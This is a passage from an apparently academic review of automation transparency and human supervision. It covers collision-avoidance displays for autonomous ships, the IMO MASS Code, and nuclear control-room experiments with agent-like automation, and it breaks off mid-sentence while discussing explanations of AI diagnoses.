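The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) assign roles to two powered ships that meet. If their courses cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way. A ship that overtakes another must also keep clear. The ship that has to move is the give-way ship, and the other is the stand-on ship. When two ships meet head-on, neither is the stand-on ship, and both turn to starboard.

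A stand-on ship holds its course and speed so that the give-way ship can predict where it will be. Its navigator therefore has to wait while the give-way ship approaches. The navigator may act once it is clear that the other ship isn't giving way, and must act once the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. The rules do not define either moment in minutes or miles.

Navigators judge the danger partly by the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance the ships will reach if both hold their course and speed. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** is its relative velocity, the ships will be closest after a time

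*t* = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and the distance between them will then be |**r** + *t* **v**|. Two ships six nautical miles apart that meet head-on at 15 knots each are closing at 30 knots. They will meet in 12 minutes, with a CPA of almost zero.

A computer can do this calculation faster than any navigator. The supervisor has to judge whether the system has found every ship that matters and worked out correctly which ships should give way. A turn also has to be early and large enough for the other ship's navigator to notice, and it must not create a conflict with a third ship.

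A navigator on the bridge can check much of this by looking out of the window, but a supervisor in a control centre ashore sees only what the ship's sensors and data link deliver. Unless the ship has cameras or other sensors that the automation does not use, the supervisor lacks the independent source of information that helped people catch errors in laboratory studies.

### From fieldwork to a layered display

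For the thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe first studied how navigators avoid collisions today. He observed and interviewed 11 navigators and combined what they did with the requirements of the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. The method, goal-directed task analysis, starts with an operator's goals, breaks each goal into decisions, and lists the information each decision requires. For example, to pass another ship safely, a navigator has to decide whether it poses a risk, and that decision requires the ship's course, speed and closest point of approach (CPA).

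The analysis identified many things a supervisor might need to know about a collision-avoidance system. Some concern its inputs, such as which ships it has detected, what type they are and whether its sensors are working. Others concern its analysis, including which ships matter, what kind of encounter each presents and where there is room to manoeuvre. The rest concern its decision, namely whether it will give way and what course and speed it plans.

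Van de Merwe and colleagues expected that showing everything on the list at once would probably overload the supervisor, while showing only isolated items might not reveal how the system had reached its decision. They sorted the information using a four-stage model of human information processing from 2000: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The last stage involves no further processing, so there were three layers to display.

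They then put the layers in the reverse of the system's processing order, with the decision first, the analysis second and the sensor data last. They reasoned that a supervisor would first want to know whether the system could avoid the collision at all. They offer this order as a plausible starting point, and it may not suit every situation. In fog, a navigator who doubts the radar might want to see the sensor data first.

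Even the simplest display, which shows only the first layer of information, includes the ship's planned track, so it helps the navigator foresee what will happen. In displays based on the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, designers usually add projections last, after the system's reasoning.

### One encounter, three layers

Van de Merwe and colleagues illustrate the layers with a radar screen that shows the supervised ship in the centre and another ship approaching head-on.

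With only the first layer, a line shows the ship's planned track over the next three six-minute steps. The letters "GW" indicate that it will give way, and a panel on the left gives its current and next actions, including its speed. The navigator can see that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard, which is already enough to raise an objection. The direction is right, but 12 degrees may be too small, because the COLREGs call for course changes that other ships can readily notice.

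The second layer colours the approaching ship red because its predicted CPA is below the system's minimum. Labels identify it as a motor vessel in a head-on encounter. Another ship turns orange because the system has taken it into account in planning the turn, although it isn't on a collision course. An indicator around the supervised ship shows where it could manoeuvre within six minutes, and tables list details of the other ships and the factors that determine a safe speed. The navigator might now find a reason for the small turn, for instance that the orange ship leaves little room to starboard.

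The third layer gives every ship the system has detected a green circle and an initial classification. The tables also show the status of the sensors.

Suppose the system has missed a trawler to starboard. With the first layer, the navigator might notice that the planned track passes close to the trawler's radar echo. The second layer leaves the trawler uncoloured, but it does the same for ships that the system has detected and judged unimportant, so the error is no clearer. Only the third layer puts green circles around the ships the system has detected, so the navigator can see that the trawler has none.

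The information that best reveals a missed ship therefore appears last, along with much that the navigator may not need. A designer could instead put the green circles in the first layer and leave the classifications and sensor tables for later. The circles are small and quick to read, and they can help the navigator notice a missed ship, which the planned track cannot do.

### Building realistic traffic

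The researchers needed traffic that navigators would find believable to test the layers, so a navigator with a naval certificate and five years' experience created 70 situations in a desktop simulator. These included crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters, and some situations with no risk of collision. The supervised ship could turn in any direction in simple situations, but in complex ones obstacles such as a buoy or another ship ruled out some manoeuvres.

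Two independent navigators reviewed the situations in a one-and-a-half-day workshop. For each one, they stated whether there was a risk of collision, what type of collision it was and whether the supervised ship should give way. They also rated how realistic, complex and likely the situation was. The team corrected the situations based on their comments.

In a second workshop, two navigators thought aloud while looking at five situations with the layers added. The researchers asked them how the system would resolve the conflict, not how they would resolve it themselves. Experienced navigators can disagree about the best manoeuvre, and a system that turns may confuse a navigator who would have slowed down, even if both solutions are safe. A good display should help the navigator understand the system's solution in such cases.

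The researchers also kept the situations manageable by never putting the supervised ship in conflict with more than one ship at a time and by leaving out bad weather and technical failures. These limits make it easier to isolate the display's effect, but they exclude many of the conditions in which automation is most likely to need human intervention.

### The experiment with 34 navigators

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. The situations had two levels of complexity. The display had four levels of transparency, which varied how much it showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

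With more transparency, navigators had better situation awareness, and their mental workload did not increase. But when the display included the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand what it had decided and planned to do.

The longer comprehension time is not surprising, because a navigator who only wants to know which way the ship will turn gains little from conflict labels and speed tables and has to find the planned track among them. The experiment shows that displaying reasons can slow the reading of a plan, but not whether those reasons would have saved navigators time if they had to judge the plan's quality.

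The layers did not add to workload, a better result than the team had expected when it designed them. However, people can often keep their effort steady by taking more time, so this result may partly depend on how much time they have.

Complex traffic reduced navigators' situation awareness, increased their workload and slowed their comprehension, whatever the level of transparency. The exception was level 2 situation awareness, which here meant understanding the system's reasoning, where transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity. As an invented example, navigators with a sparse display might answer 75 per cent of questions about the system's reasoning correctly in simple traffic but only 60 per cent in complex traffic, while navigators with a full display answer 85 per cent correctly in both.

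Navigators may need to be told the reasons for the system's actions more in complex traffic, where those reasons are harder to guess. On open water, with one ship crossing from starboard, the COLREGs largely determine what the system should do. If a buoy blocks a turn to one side and another ship blocks a turn to the other, the system could be slowing down for any of several reasons.

Scali and Macredie argued in 2019 that transparency breaks down when the environment becomes too complex. Transparency helped these navigators understand the system most in complex traffic. But they also took longest there, so the experiment doesn't show whether a short deadline would have caused the breakdown that Scali and Macredie predicted.

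Part of the improvement may have arisen because the researchers asked about the system's reasoning, which gave an advantage to navigators whose display showed it. The result is still informative, because those navigators had to find and understand the information. But knowing why a system plans to turn is only one step towards noticing that it shouldn't. The navigators interpreted still traffic pictures, so the experiment does not show whether they would have stopped a dangerous manoeuvre. A stricter test would ask something they could answer from any of the displays, such as whether the planned turn is safe.

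### What slower reading costs at sea

Whether the extra reading time matters depends on how far apart the ships are. Suppose two ships meet head-on at equal speeds and only one of them turns. If the distance between them at that moment is *R* and the ship turns through an angle *α*, they will pass at a distance of

CPA = *R* sin(*α*/2).

This ignores the time the ship takes to turn. The table applies the formula to the two ships from earlier, which start six nautical miles apart and would meet in 12 minutes. All distances are in nautical miles.

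| Delay before the turn | Distance between ships | CPA after a 12-degree turn | CPA after a 30-degree turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 0.63 | 1.55 |
| 3 minutes | 4.5 | 0.47 | 1.16 |
| 6 minutes | 3.0 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| 9 minutes | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

If the system fails to turn and the navigator has to do it, another 20 seconds of reading reduces the passing distance by about 30 metres for the smaller turn and 80 metres for the larger one. Choosing the smaller turn when the larger one was needed reduces it by more than 0.9 nautical miles, or about 1,700 metres. In open water, a display that improves the navigator's decision can therefore add far more passing distance than 20 seconds of reading takes away. If the system is already making the right turn, the reading doesn't reduce the passing distance, because the ship turns while the navigator reads.

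A delay of 20 seconds matters more when the ships are close. At one nautical mile, the same two ships would meet in two minutes, and 20 seconds is a sixth of that. A large ship also responds slowly to its rudder, so a turn must begin well before the two minutes are up to be useful. A navigator could face this situation when a ship emerges from behind a headland, or when a give-way ship that seemed about to turn never does.

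Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore warn developers to be careful when extending transparency to time-critical applications. In their earlier paper on the layers, they suggest that the right amount of information may depend on the time available to intervene, the complexity of the traffic and the degree of human oversight. A display could follow this advice by showing the system's reasoning while the other ship is still far away, and only the planned track and detected ships when little time remains. But in complex traffic, the navigators understood the reasoning better when they could see it, and traffic is often complex when time is short. A designer would then have to choose between a display that is quicker to read and one that helps navigators understand the system's reasoning.

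The extra time also adds up if one person ashore supervises several ships, so an increase that hardly matters to a navigator on a bridge could matter a great deal in a control centre. If it takes 40 seconds to understand what one ship is doing, checking five takes 200 seconds. If showing the system's reasons adds 20 seconds per ship, checking all five takes 300 seconds, and the supervisor doesn't get to the last ship for four minutes.

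### Navigators who understand but do not act

Madsen and colleagues came closer to testing what navigators do with the information. They designed layers of labels, diagrams and simulations for a collision-avoidance system and tested them in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. They measured awareness with Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which researchers interrupt a simulation to question participants.

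The layers did not improve awareness equally at all three of Endsley's levels, so the result is less favourable than van de Merwe's. The two studies are not fully independent, because van de Merwe also co-authored Madsen's. Participants preferred the layers that helped them foresee events, but this does not show that they foresaw events more accurately.

The tendency towards passive decisions is harder to interpret. Navigators may have left the system alone because they could see that its plan was good, which would be appropriate reliance. Or a neat line across the chart may have made the outcome look certain, so they stopped looking for other ships. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to include some wrong plans and count how many the navigators stopped. Madsen and colleagues concluded that designers need to balance the information they present against what people can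 take in.

The effect of passivity also depends on what happens if the navigator does nothing. *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* describes a mock-up that navigators tried in a full-mission simulator. It drew a suggested route on the electronic chart, either to avoid a collision or to maintain course and speed. If a system with this display only gives advice, a passive navigator leaves the ship on its present course, which could lead to a collision that the advice would have prevented. If the system also steers, a passive navigator accepts whatever it does, which could include a bad turn.

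### A predictor that reveals its own uncertainty

Ship pilots, the local experts who board ships to guide them through harbours and narrow channels, use a display that predicts where the ship will be if it keeps moving as it is now. The prediction relies on satellite position readings, which jump around slightly, so software filters them to produce a steadier estimate of the ship's movement.

Strong smoothing removes the jumps but makes the filter react late when the ship changes speed or starts to turn. If a ship approaching its berth is slowing by 1.2 knots per minute and the software averages its speed over the last 20 seconds, the average lags about ten seconds behind, so it is 0.2 knots too high. Over a three-minute prediction, this adds nearly 19 metres of error, which is a lot next to a quay.

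An ordinary predictor shows only a single outline of the ship, so the pilot can't see the effect of this choice. Researchers in the Swedish RESKILL project (2017–2021) developed a transparent version that, according to Linköping University, shows how different filter settings change the predicted movement. If the predictions nearly coincide, the pilot knows that the setting hardly matters, but if they diverge, the pilot has a reason to look out of the window and leave a larger margin.

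Overlapping predicted outlines on the chart show the pilot how much the prediction depends on a technical choice, without the separate reading that a written reason for a turn would require. They are also more informative than a confidence percentage, because their spread shows in which direction the prediction might be wrong and by how many metres. But several outlines could clutter the chart in a busy harbour, and all of them would be wrong if the satellite signal were faulty.

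Linköping University presents the predictor as a design example and reports no results on pilots' performance. The university's follow-up project aims to involve users throughout the design, use eye tracking to adapt explanations, and let people explore transparency functions during training. Such training could be particularly useful for the predictor, because a pilot who has compared filter settings in a simulator would recognise a lagging prediction much faster than one who first sees the difference a few metres from the quay.

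### What other ships can see

The displays described so far inform only the ship's own supervisor. Thomas Porathe, who studies human factors in shipping, argues that navigators on other ships also need to be able to tell what an autonomous ship is going to do.

The COLREGs partly support this argument, because they depend on each ship anticipating the other. The navigator of a stand-on ship has to judge whether the give-way ship is about to act. If the give-way ship has a crew, the navigator can rely on experience of how people usually steer, or call the bridge by radio. An autonomous ship may turn earlier or later than a person would, and there may be nobody on its bridge to answer.

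If an autonomous ship broadcast its planned track, navigators on nearby ships could see a turn before it began. Marking the ships it had detected might be even more useful. A fishing skipper whose boat was not marked would know straight away not to wait for the autonomous ship to give way.

Sharing intentions also creates risks. A navigator who sees that an autonomous ship plans to give way may wait too long to act if the ship then fails to turn. Plans can also change, and two ships that each adjust to the other's latest plan could turn towards the same water. The rules avoid this by giving only one ship the duty to give way in most encounters, and a shared plan would help only if navigators still kept to those roles. The other navigator would also have one more thing to read in the same few minutes.

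Better equipment for sending such information is coming. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, has adopted a resolution on the VHF data exchange system, an alternative to the system that ships now use to broadcast their identity and position (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The new system carries more data, faster, and can authenticate the sender, which makes false positions harder to transmit. IMO expects the new regulations to enter into force on 1 January 2028. The system could carry planned tracks, but ships would still need a common format for them, and navigators would need to know how binding they were.

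### What IMO asks of operator displays

In May 2026, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. According to IMO, governments can try it out before a mandatory version follows. IMO expects to adopt that version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032.

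The code also covers individual autonomous functions on ships with a crew, so it is relevant to navigators on the bridge as well as operators ashore. It defines a control action as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing an action. Van de Merwe and colleagues used the same four stages for their layers.

IMO asks for transparency in general terms, but several provisions bear directly on what an operator should see and be able to do:

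| Subject | What the code calls for |
|---|---|
| Oversight | Operators can interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions as appropriate and override it |
| Time | Operators have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situation awareness |
| Reasoning | The navigation system makes its information and analysis accessible as necessary |
| Alerts | One alert per situation if practicable, with its cause available at least on request |
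| Takeover | A simple override, independent of the system it controls, that works immediately |
| Remote control | Operators know the state of the data link and where control currently lies |

These provisions favour a layered display over one that shows everything at once. The reasoning must be accessible but need not stay on the screen, and an operator may have to ask for the cause of an alert. However, in the laboratory experiments on optional explanations, people asked for more information mainly when a case looked difficult. A navigator might therefore never open the layer that would reveal an error in a turn that looks routine.

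IMO does not put a figure on "ample time". This is understandable in a code that covers everything from ocean crossings to harbour approaches, but it leaves whoever designs and approves each ship to decide how much time is enough. A designer could do this by measuring how long operators take to understand the display and comparing that with the time available in the most urgent encounter the ship is meant to handle. Comprehension times from the 2024 experiment would be a starting point, though operators who have to leave another task first would need longer.

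The code also sets an ambitious goal for takeovers, which is that operators should always be able and prepared to take over the system's responsibilities without risk to the outcome. Research on people who are out of the loop gives little reason to think that a display alone can achieve this. IMO also asks for other measures, including watchkeeping duties that keep operators attentive and alerts when a critical system is about to leave the conditions it can handle. Such alerts give operators more time to respond, which is often more useful than a better explanation once that time is already running out.

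IMO recognises that an operator who can supervise one ship from a control centre may not be able to supervise two. If a centre approved for one ship adds another, the authorities may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. Alert displays for several ships should sort alerts by ship and let an operator pass some of them to a colleague.

Sea trials have so far provided more evidence about the ships than about their supervisors. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) describes the *Zhi Fei* as the first ship to complete a fully autonomous container voyage from end to end, and IMO reports that a growing number of trials have succeeded. A voyage without problems shows that the automation can work in those conditions, but not whether a supervisor would have noticed in time if it had missed a trawler.

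The code could help produce that evidence. IMO wants remote operators to help test systems in realistic scenarios before certification, and it wants ships to keep records of automated decisions for at least 30 days. If operators also recorded when they understood a manoeuvre and why they did or did not intervene, researchers could compare their judgements with what the system had detected. The Maritime Safety Committee plans to set up a working group in December 2026 to prepare a framework for gaining experience with the code. The committee could ask for such records before the rules become binding.

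## Reactor crews and automation that acts for them

A reactor crew works with many automatic functions at once, whereas the navigators in the ship experiments judged a single system that did one job. Some software can also carry out written procedures that the crew would otherwise work through themselves. Experiments with licensed crews suggest that they benefit from seeing what the automation of individual pumps and valves is doing, but the experiments did not show the same benefit when a program ran the plant for them.

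### How a control room runs

In a typical crew, the reactor operator controls the reactor and its cooling, the turbine operator controls the turbine and generator, and the shift supervisor directs them both. Field operators work out in the plant, where they can inspect equipment and turn valves by hand. Some crews also have a shift technical advisor, an engineer who gives a second opinion on the state of the plant.

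Alarms alert the crew when a value has left its normal range. One fault can set off many alarms, because a failed pump changes flows, pressures and temperatures elsewhere. The crew then follow a written procedure. The supervisor typically reads out a step, and an operator checks a value or starts a pump and reports back. If the plant doesn't respond as expected, the procedure may give an alternative.

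Automatic functions also act on the plant. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists five types, shown here with invented examples.

| Function | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Blocks actions in safety-critical situations | A valve stays shut while the pressure behind it is too high |
| Controller | Regulates a value such as power, temperature or pressure | A feedwater valve opens further when a tank's level drops |
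| Limitation | Keeps the plant within its operating limits | Reactor power falls after a pump stops |
| Protection | Keeps the plant within its safety limits | The reactor shuts down |
| Program | Switches a group of components on or off in a fixed order | A pump starts after its valves have opened |

All five are component-level automation because they are tied to particular equipment. They can confuse a crew who cannot see them. If an operator tries to open a valve and nothing happens, the valve may be broken or an interlock may be blocking it. A mark beside the valve that names the interlock saves the operator from investigating a fault that doesn't exist.

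Agent-oriented automation takes over a whole task. Computer-based procedures are a step in that direction. According to Skraaning and colleagues, these procedures can keep the crew's place, check that an operator has chosen the correct component, do calculations and offer only the steps that fit the situation. If the software also carries out the steps, the crew's job changes from following the procedure to checking that the software follows it correctly.

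### Transparency about individual equipment

Skraaning and Jamieson compared these two kinds of automation in three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators. In the first two, the displays showed the crew interlocks, controllers, limitations, protections and automatic programs. Both experiments appeared to confirm that transparency improves human performance. The 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues noted that crews responded sooner to upsets.

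Two older experiments from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, show in more detail what such displays add. In *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, Skjerve, Strand and Saarni (2002) gave licensed operators two types of automation malfunction to deal with. One interface reported the automatic system's activity explicitly, in graphics and words. The other gave only implicit information, so operators had to infer what the automation was doing.

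In the first of these experiments, the explicit interface had no clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed together, but the researchers learned which parts of the display needed changing. In the second experiment, the interface had a clear effect, and the researchers drew up recommendations for designing explicit feedback.

These are probably the same two experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson later described, though this is an inference from the matching simulator, type of participant and subject. If they are the same, the two accounts disagree about the first experiment, which Skjerve and colleagues considered inconclusive and Skraaning and Jamieson counted in favour of transparency. A later analysis can find an effect that an earlier one missed, especially if it uses a different measure of performance, but the second experiment would still be the more secure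 evidence.

The 2002 results also show how much the details of a display matter. If the researchers had stopped after the first attempt, they might have concluded that telling operators about component-level automation was pointless.

### A program that ran the start-up

In the third experiment, at Halden in 2009, a program took control of the plant and carried out procedures, and dedicated displays showed its activities. *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011), a report on a Norwegian human-factors meeting, includes slides by Jamieson that describe what appears to be the same program, called Plant Automation.

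The program was meant to bring the reactor from a cold start to 50 per cent power. It also did basic monitoring for deviations while the plant ran normally. The operators had to support it when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning note in their 2018 slides that the operators were unfamiliar with automation that actively controlled a whole plant.

The crew could follow the program on two main displays. One divided the start-up into sectors, each representing part of the procedure, so that the crew could see how much of the start-up was complete. The other used circles to show the program's status and planned activities. It also gave details of the current steps, including alarms, and contained most of the controls for communicating with the program.

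If the program ran into a problem, it paused and held the plant in its current state. In one example, a fault occurred in the seal steam, which stops leaks around the turbine shaft. The program waited until an operator fixed the fault and pressed "Continue".

The results in the 2011 slides were mixed:

- Overall task performance was no different with the program than without it.
- The crews became worse at detecting problems.
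- The displays increased their trust in the automation.
- Operators generally liked the design, which gave them a good overview and helped them predict what would happen.
- They found it unclear what to do when the program paused, and wanted more control over it.

The crews also verified less information, according to the 2022 review. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that the benefits they had seen for component-level automation did not carry over to this program, and they advised designers to be cautious about applying the transparency principle to agents.

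The drop in detection is worrying even though the overall score did not change. When the program detects a problem and pauses, the crew gain time to read its displays, provided the plant can safely stay as it is. But if a valve sticks and the program cannot detect it, the start-up continues. The crew then have to notice the valve themselves, and the time available to respond is already passing before they know that anything is wrong.

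Higher trust makes this combination worse. With the displays they liked, the crews trusted the automation more but did worse at the part of the job that only they could do. In the convoy experiments, too, the people who trusted the agent most did not catch the most errors.

### Why the crews noticed less

Skraaning and colleagues treat the 2009 result as showing that making automation transparent can overload operators and distract them from core tasks, which is a natural reading. The designers had considered whether to combine the automation and plant displays or keep them separate. Separate displays make a crew look back and forth between them.

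However, the crew's role also changed. An operator who starts a pump normally checks its flow and pressure to see whether the action worked. If the program starts the pump, that check is no longer part of the operator's own action, so it is easier to skip. The program also checked for simple deviations, which gave the crew a reason to check for them less. So the crew could have missed problems even without being overloaded.

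Jamieson and Skraaning searched the 2009 data for other signs that crews had lost track of the plant, or were "out of the loop". They combined measures of situation awareness and task performance with video, simulator logs, interviews and the judgements of a process expert, who pressed a button when the crew seemed to have lost touch with events. They found 17 probable cases and 127 in which the crew appeared to be in the loop. After specialists examined the 17 more closely, the researchers concluded that the expected drop in performance was absent.

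This makes a severe loss of awareness unlikely, but smaller lapses are still possible. A crew can understand the plant's overall state and still miss one drifting value.

A poor display could also have been responsible. Operators complained that they did not know what to do when the program paused, which could have delayed their response to problems the program had found. A poor display less convincingly explains why they missed problems the program had not found. But the crews had tried only one design for showing a new kind of agent, and the first version of a much simpler display had not worked in the 2002 experiments either.

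Finally, the experiment may have been too small or too noisy to reveal a benefit. It also varied staffing for more than one reactor unit, overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios, which could all have affected the crews' performance. Licensed crews are hard to recruit, and small samples can detect only large effects. For example, if eight crews each try two displays, a standard test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference only if it is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between each crew's two scores. With 24 crews, the difference need only be about 0.6 times that standard deviation.

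A small sample can explain why a benefit did not show up, but it does not easily explain why detection got worse, unless that result was due to chance. The data therefore suggest that low sensitivity is not the full explanation. If crews got the program and its displays together, the data cannot separate the effect of the displays from the effect of the new role. The invented results below illustrate the comparisons a suitable experiment would need to make.

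| Who runs the start-up | What the crew see | Deviations noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | Ordinary plant displays | 80% |
| Program | Ordinary plant displays | 72% |
| Program | Plant displays and separate displays for the program | 60% |
| Program | Plant displays with the same information added to them | 76% |

Researchers with only the first and third rows would see a drop of 20 percentage points and could blame either the program or its displays. The second row shows that the new role accounts for eight of those points and the separate displays for the other 12. The fourth row shows that crews do better when the same information appears beside the equipment, so the problem would be the location of the information, not the amount.

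Eye tracking could help too. If crews with the extra displays looked less often at the drifting values, this would support the attention explanation. If they looked just as often but did not react, their new role or their trust in the program would be the more likely cause.

### Whether more automation weakens crews

Another way to test the role explanation is to vary how much work the automation does. According to Wickens and Sebok's lumberjack analogy, more automation helps in routine work but makes failures harder to handle. If this is always true, crews supervising the start-up program would have missed more problems whatever their displays showed.

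Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the prediction held in real control rooms. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they had already questioned whether the existing data could support design decisions for complex work. The prediction rests mainly on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, and its authors accept that it lacked studies of real operators in complex settings.

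Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with expert operators in a full-scope simulator. The operators used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system, working manually and with three increasing degrees of automation. In the failure scenario, a valve did not close.

More automation did not significantly change how well the operators dealt with the failed valve. As automation increased, their situation awareness improved, contrary to the prediction, but they also reported more of the difficulties associated with being out of the loop.

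The 2018 slides give the test statistics. The last column below recalculates each effect size as partial eta squared, the share of the variation that the degree of automation explains once other known sources have been set aside:

*η²* = (*F* × *df₁*) / (*F* × *df₁* + *df₂*)

In each test, *df₁* is 3 and *df₂* is 63.

| Measure | *F* | Reported effect size | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | 2.68 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
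| Cooperation between operators and automation | 14.69 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Out-of-the-loop difficulties | 5.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The formula reproduces two of the three reported values but not the one for situation awareness. Unless the researchers calculated that value differently, awareness improved much less than the slides suggest. The improvement was also only borderline significant (p = 0.05), so it is weak evidence that automation made operators more aware.

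A 2002 experiment on a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient (p < 0.014). It found no effect on handling failures, awareness or workload. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge reasons for caution: most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, object that the 2020 study did not test their prediction. The analogy concerns failures of the automation, but in this experiment the valve failed and the procedure system kept working. A system that helps a crew manage faults might well make them better at handling a broken valve. To test the analogy, the researchers would have had to make the procedure system disappear, suggest a wrong step or omit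 a critical fact about the plant.

This objection is sound and especially important for transparency. A crew can often tell from the plant's instruments that a valve has stayed open, but they may need to see what the procedure system is doing to notice that it has skipped a step. Operators who handle a stuck valve well won't necessarily notice a skipped step.

Wickens and colleagues also criticise the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant parameters were. An operator can know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated criticism of the measure, and pointed out in their 2018 slides that it responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another Halden experiment. That shows that it measures something real, but not that it measures what operators know about current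 values.

The critics' remaining complaints are about the study's sensitivity and balance. The counterbalanced design had eight crews in each condition, the study did not measure routine performance, and the researchers gave little weight to the operators' own reports of difficulty. Wickens and colleagues conclude that the question remains open for complex work. Their conclusion is more convincing than the original claim that the analogy has little to offer designers of such systems.

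High and low automation are also hard to compare in a working plant. Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed a 1998 Halden experiment in which three specialists had classified six realistic scenarios by how much automation they involved. The researchers tried to check the classifications using records of how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how much manual work had replaced them. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification.

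They took this as a sign that the amount of automation cannot be separated from the work. Suppose three automatic controllers run quietly for an hour in one scenario, while in another a protection acts once and the crew spend ten minutes dealing with the consequences. The first scenario is more automated if we count active minutes, but the second may be more automated if we measure how much the automation changed the crew's work.

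The procedure studies therefore give some reason to think that automation doesn't always weaken a crew, so the new role is a less certain explanation for the 2009 result. But automation that helps test relief valves does much less than automation that controls a whole start-up, and that difference may explain why only the start-up automation made crews worse at detecting problems.

### Showing the effect on the equipment

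Jamieson's 2011 slides contrast two ways of designing for automation. If designers treat automation as a machine, the main problem is that people cannot see what it is doing, so designers should make this visible. If they treat it as a team member, the main problem is its isolation, so they should also let people direct it. The slides cite a 2004 list of ten requirements for an automated team player, including predictability and the ability to model other people's intentions and to negotiate. They also quote researchers who found such a team player much harder to build than to imagine.

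The three simulator experiments suggest showing operators what the automation is doing to the equipment, a middle course between full disclosure and hidden automation. An operator who looks at a valve would see that a program has opened it, or that a controller is holding it open further than usual. The information would appear where the operator already has a reason to look, near flow and pressure readings they could compare it with.

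This would be most useful when automation hides a fault by compensating for it. Imagine a tank that supplies 100 kilograms of water a second. A controller keeps the level steady by adjusting the inflow. A leak begins and grows by one kilogram per second every minute. As long as the level stays constant,

inflow = normal outflow + leak.

The controller can raise the inflow to no more than 120 kilograms per second.

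| Minutes after the leak begins | Leak (kg/s) | Inflow (kg/s) | Water level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | Normal |
| 5 | 5 | 105 | Normal |
| 20 | 20 | 120 | Normal |
| 30 | 30 | 120 | Falling, with a net loss of 10 kg/s |

A crew who watch only the level see nothing wrong for 20 minutes. If the display shows inflow beside outflow, a crew who notice a difference of five kilograms per second can start looking for the leak after five minutes, without reading an explanation.

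A message from an agent might not help here. "Maintaining tank level" would accurately describe its goal, its action and its success, and "because the level tends to fall" would be a true reason, but neither would reveal the leak. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists ways in which automation can fail, and two of them fit this case. Active automation can hide failures of individual components, and it can keep pursuing its general goals without detecting those failures.

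In a 2002 case study reprinted in Johnsen's report, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues applied similar thinking to more advanced automation. They studied model-based predictive controllers, which optimise large sections of an industrial process such as refining. Operators had to follow the controllers through tables of numbers on several pages of displays, which supported monitoring and diagnosis poorly. The researchers redesigned the displays to make the controllers' behaviour easier to see and adjust. This suggests that the approach can extend beyond a single valve or pump.

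A display has to distinguish a command from its result. If a light comes on when a program sends a valve the command to close, the crew may believe the valve has closed when it is stuck open. The display should therefore also show the valve's measured position or the flow through it, preferably from an instrument that the program does not use.

The equipment also cannot show what a program will do next. By the time a crew see that the wrong valve has opened, it may be too late to prevent the consequences. The plant diagram could highlight the next valve before the program moves it and show the expected flow. This would give the crew a short warning and let them check the actual flow against the expected one afterwards.

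None of the three experiments tested such a display with an agent. The case for it comes from comparing experiments that used different automation, tasks and displays, so something other than where the information appeared may explain the difference. A fair test would give crews the same start-up program and the same information about it, once on separate displays and once on the plant diagram.

### Explaining AI diagnoses to crews

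Newer systems may tell a crew what is wrong with the plant instead of only carrying out a procedure for them. Idaho National Laboratory in the United States has developed several versions of a computerised operator support system, which assesses the plant, makes calculations and recommends actions but does not carry them out. Skraaning and colleagues say it is meant to reduce the crew's workload and support their judgement during fast-moving, complex events. The crew have the least time to find out how the system works during these events.

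A 2020 report anticipated that learning systems would appear in diagnosis, alarm handling and procedure automation. It set out two requirements: operators must be able to understand and predict the automation, and the plant's owner and regulator must be able to trace what went wrong after a failure. An explanation written for one purpose may not suit the other, because an investigator may have months to examine every input to a diagnosis, while an operator may have a minute to decide whether to believe it.

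If a system's calculations are too opaque to follow, its developers may have it give the crew a simplified reason after each diagnosis. Such a reason can be hard to use to check whether the diagnosis is right. Suppose a system's diagnoses are right 90 per cent of the time, and it always gives a plausible reason. After reading the reason, a crew should still be 90 per cent confident in the diagnosis, because the reason would have been just as plausible if the diagnosis had been wrong.

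An independent measurement would tell them more. Suppose the system diagnoses a leak, and a separate sensor agrees in 95 per cent of cases where the diagnosis is right but only 30 per cent where it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, if the sensor agrees, the chance that the diagnosis is right becomes

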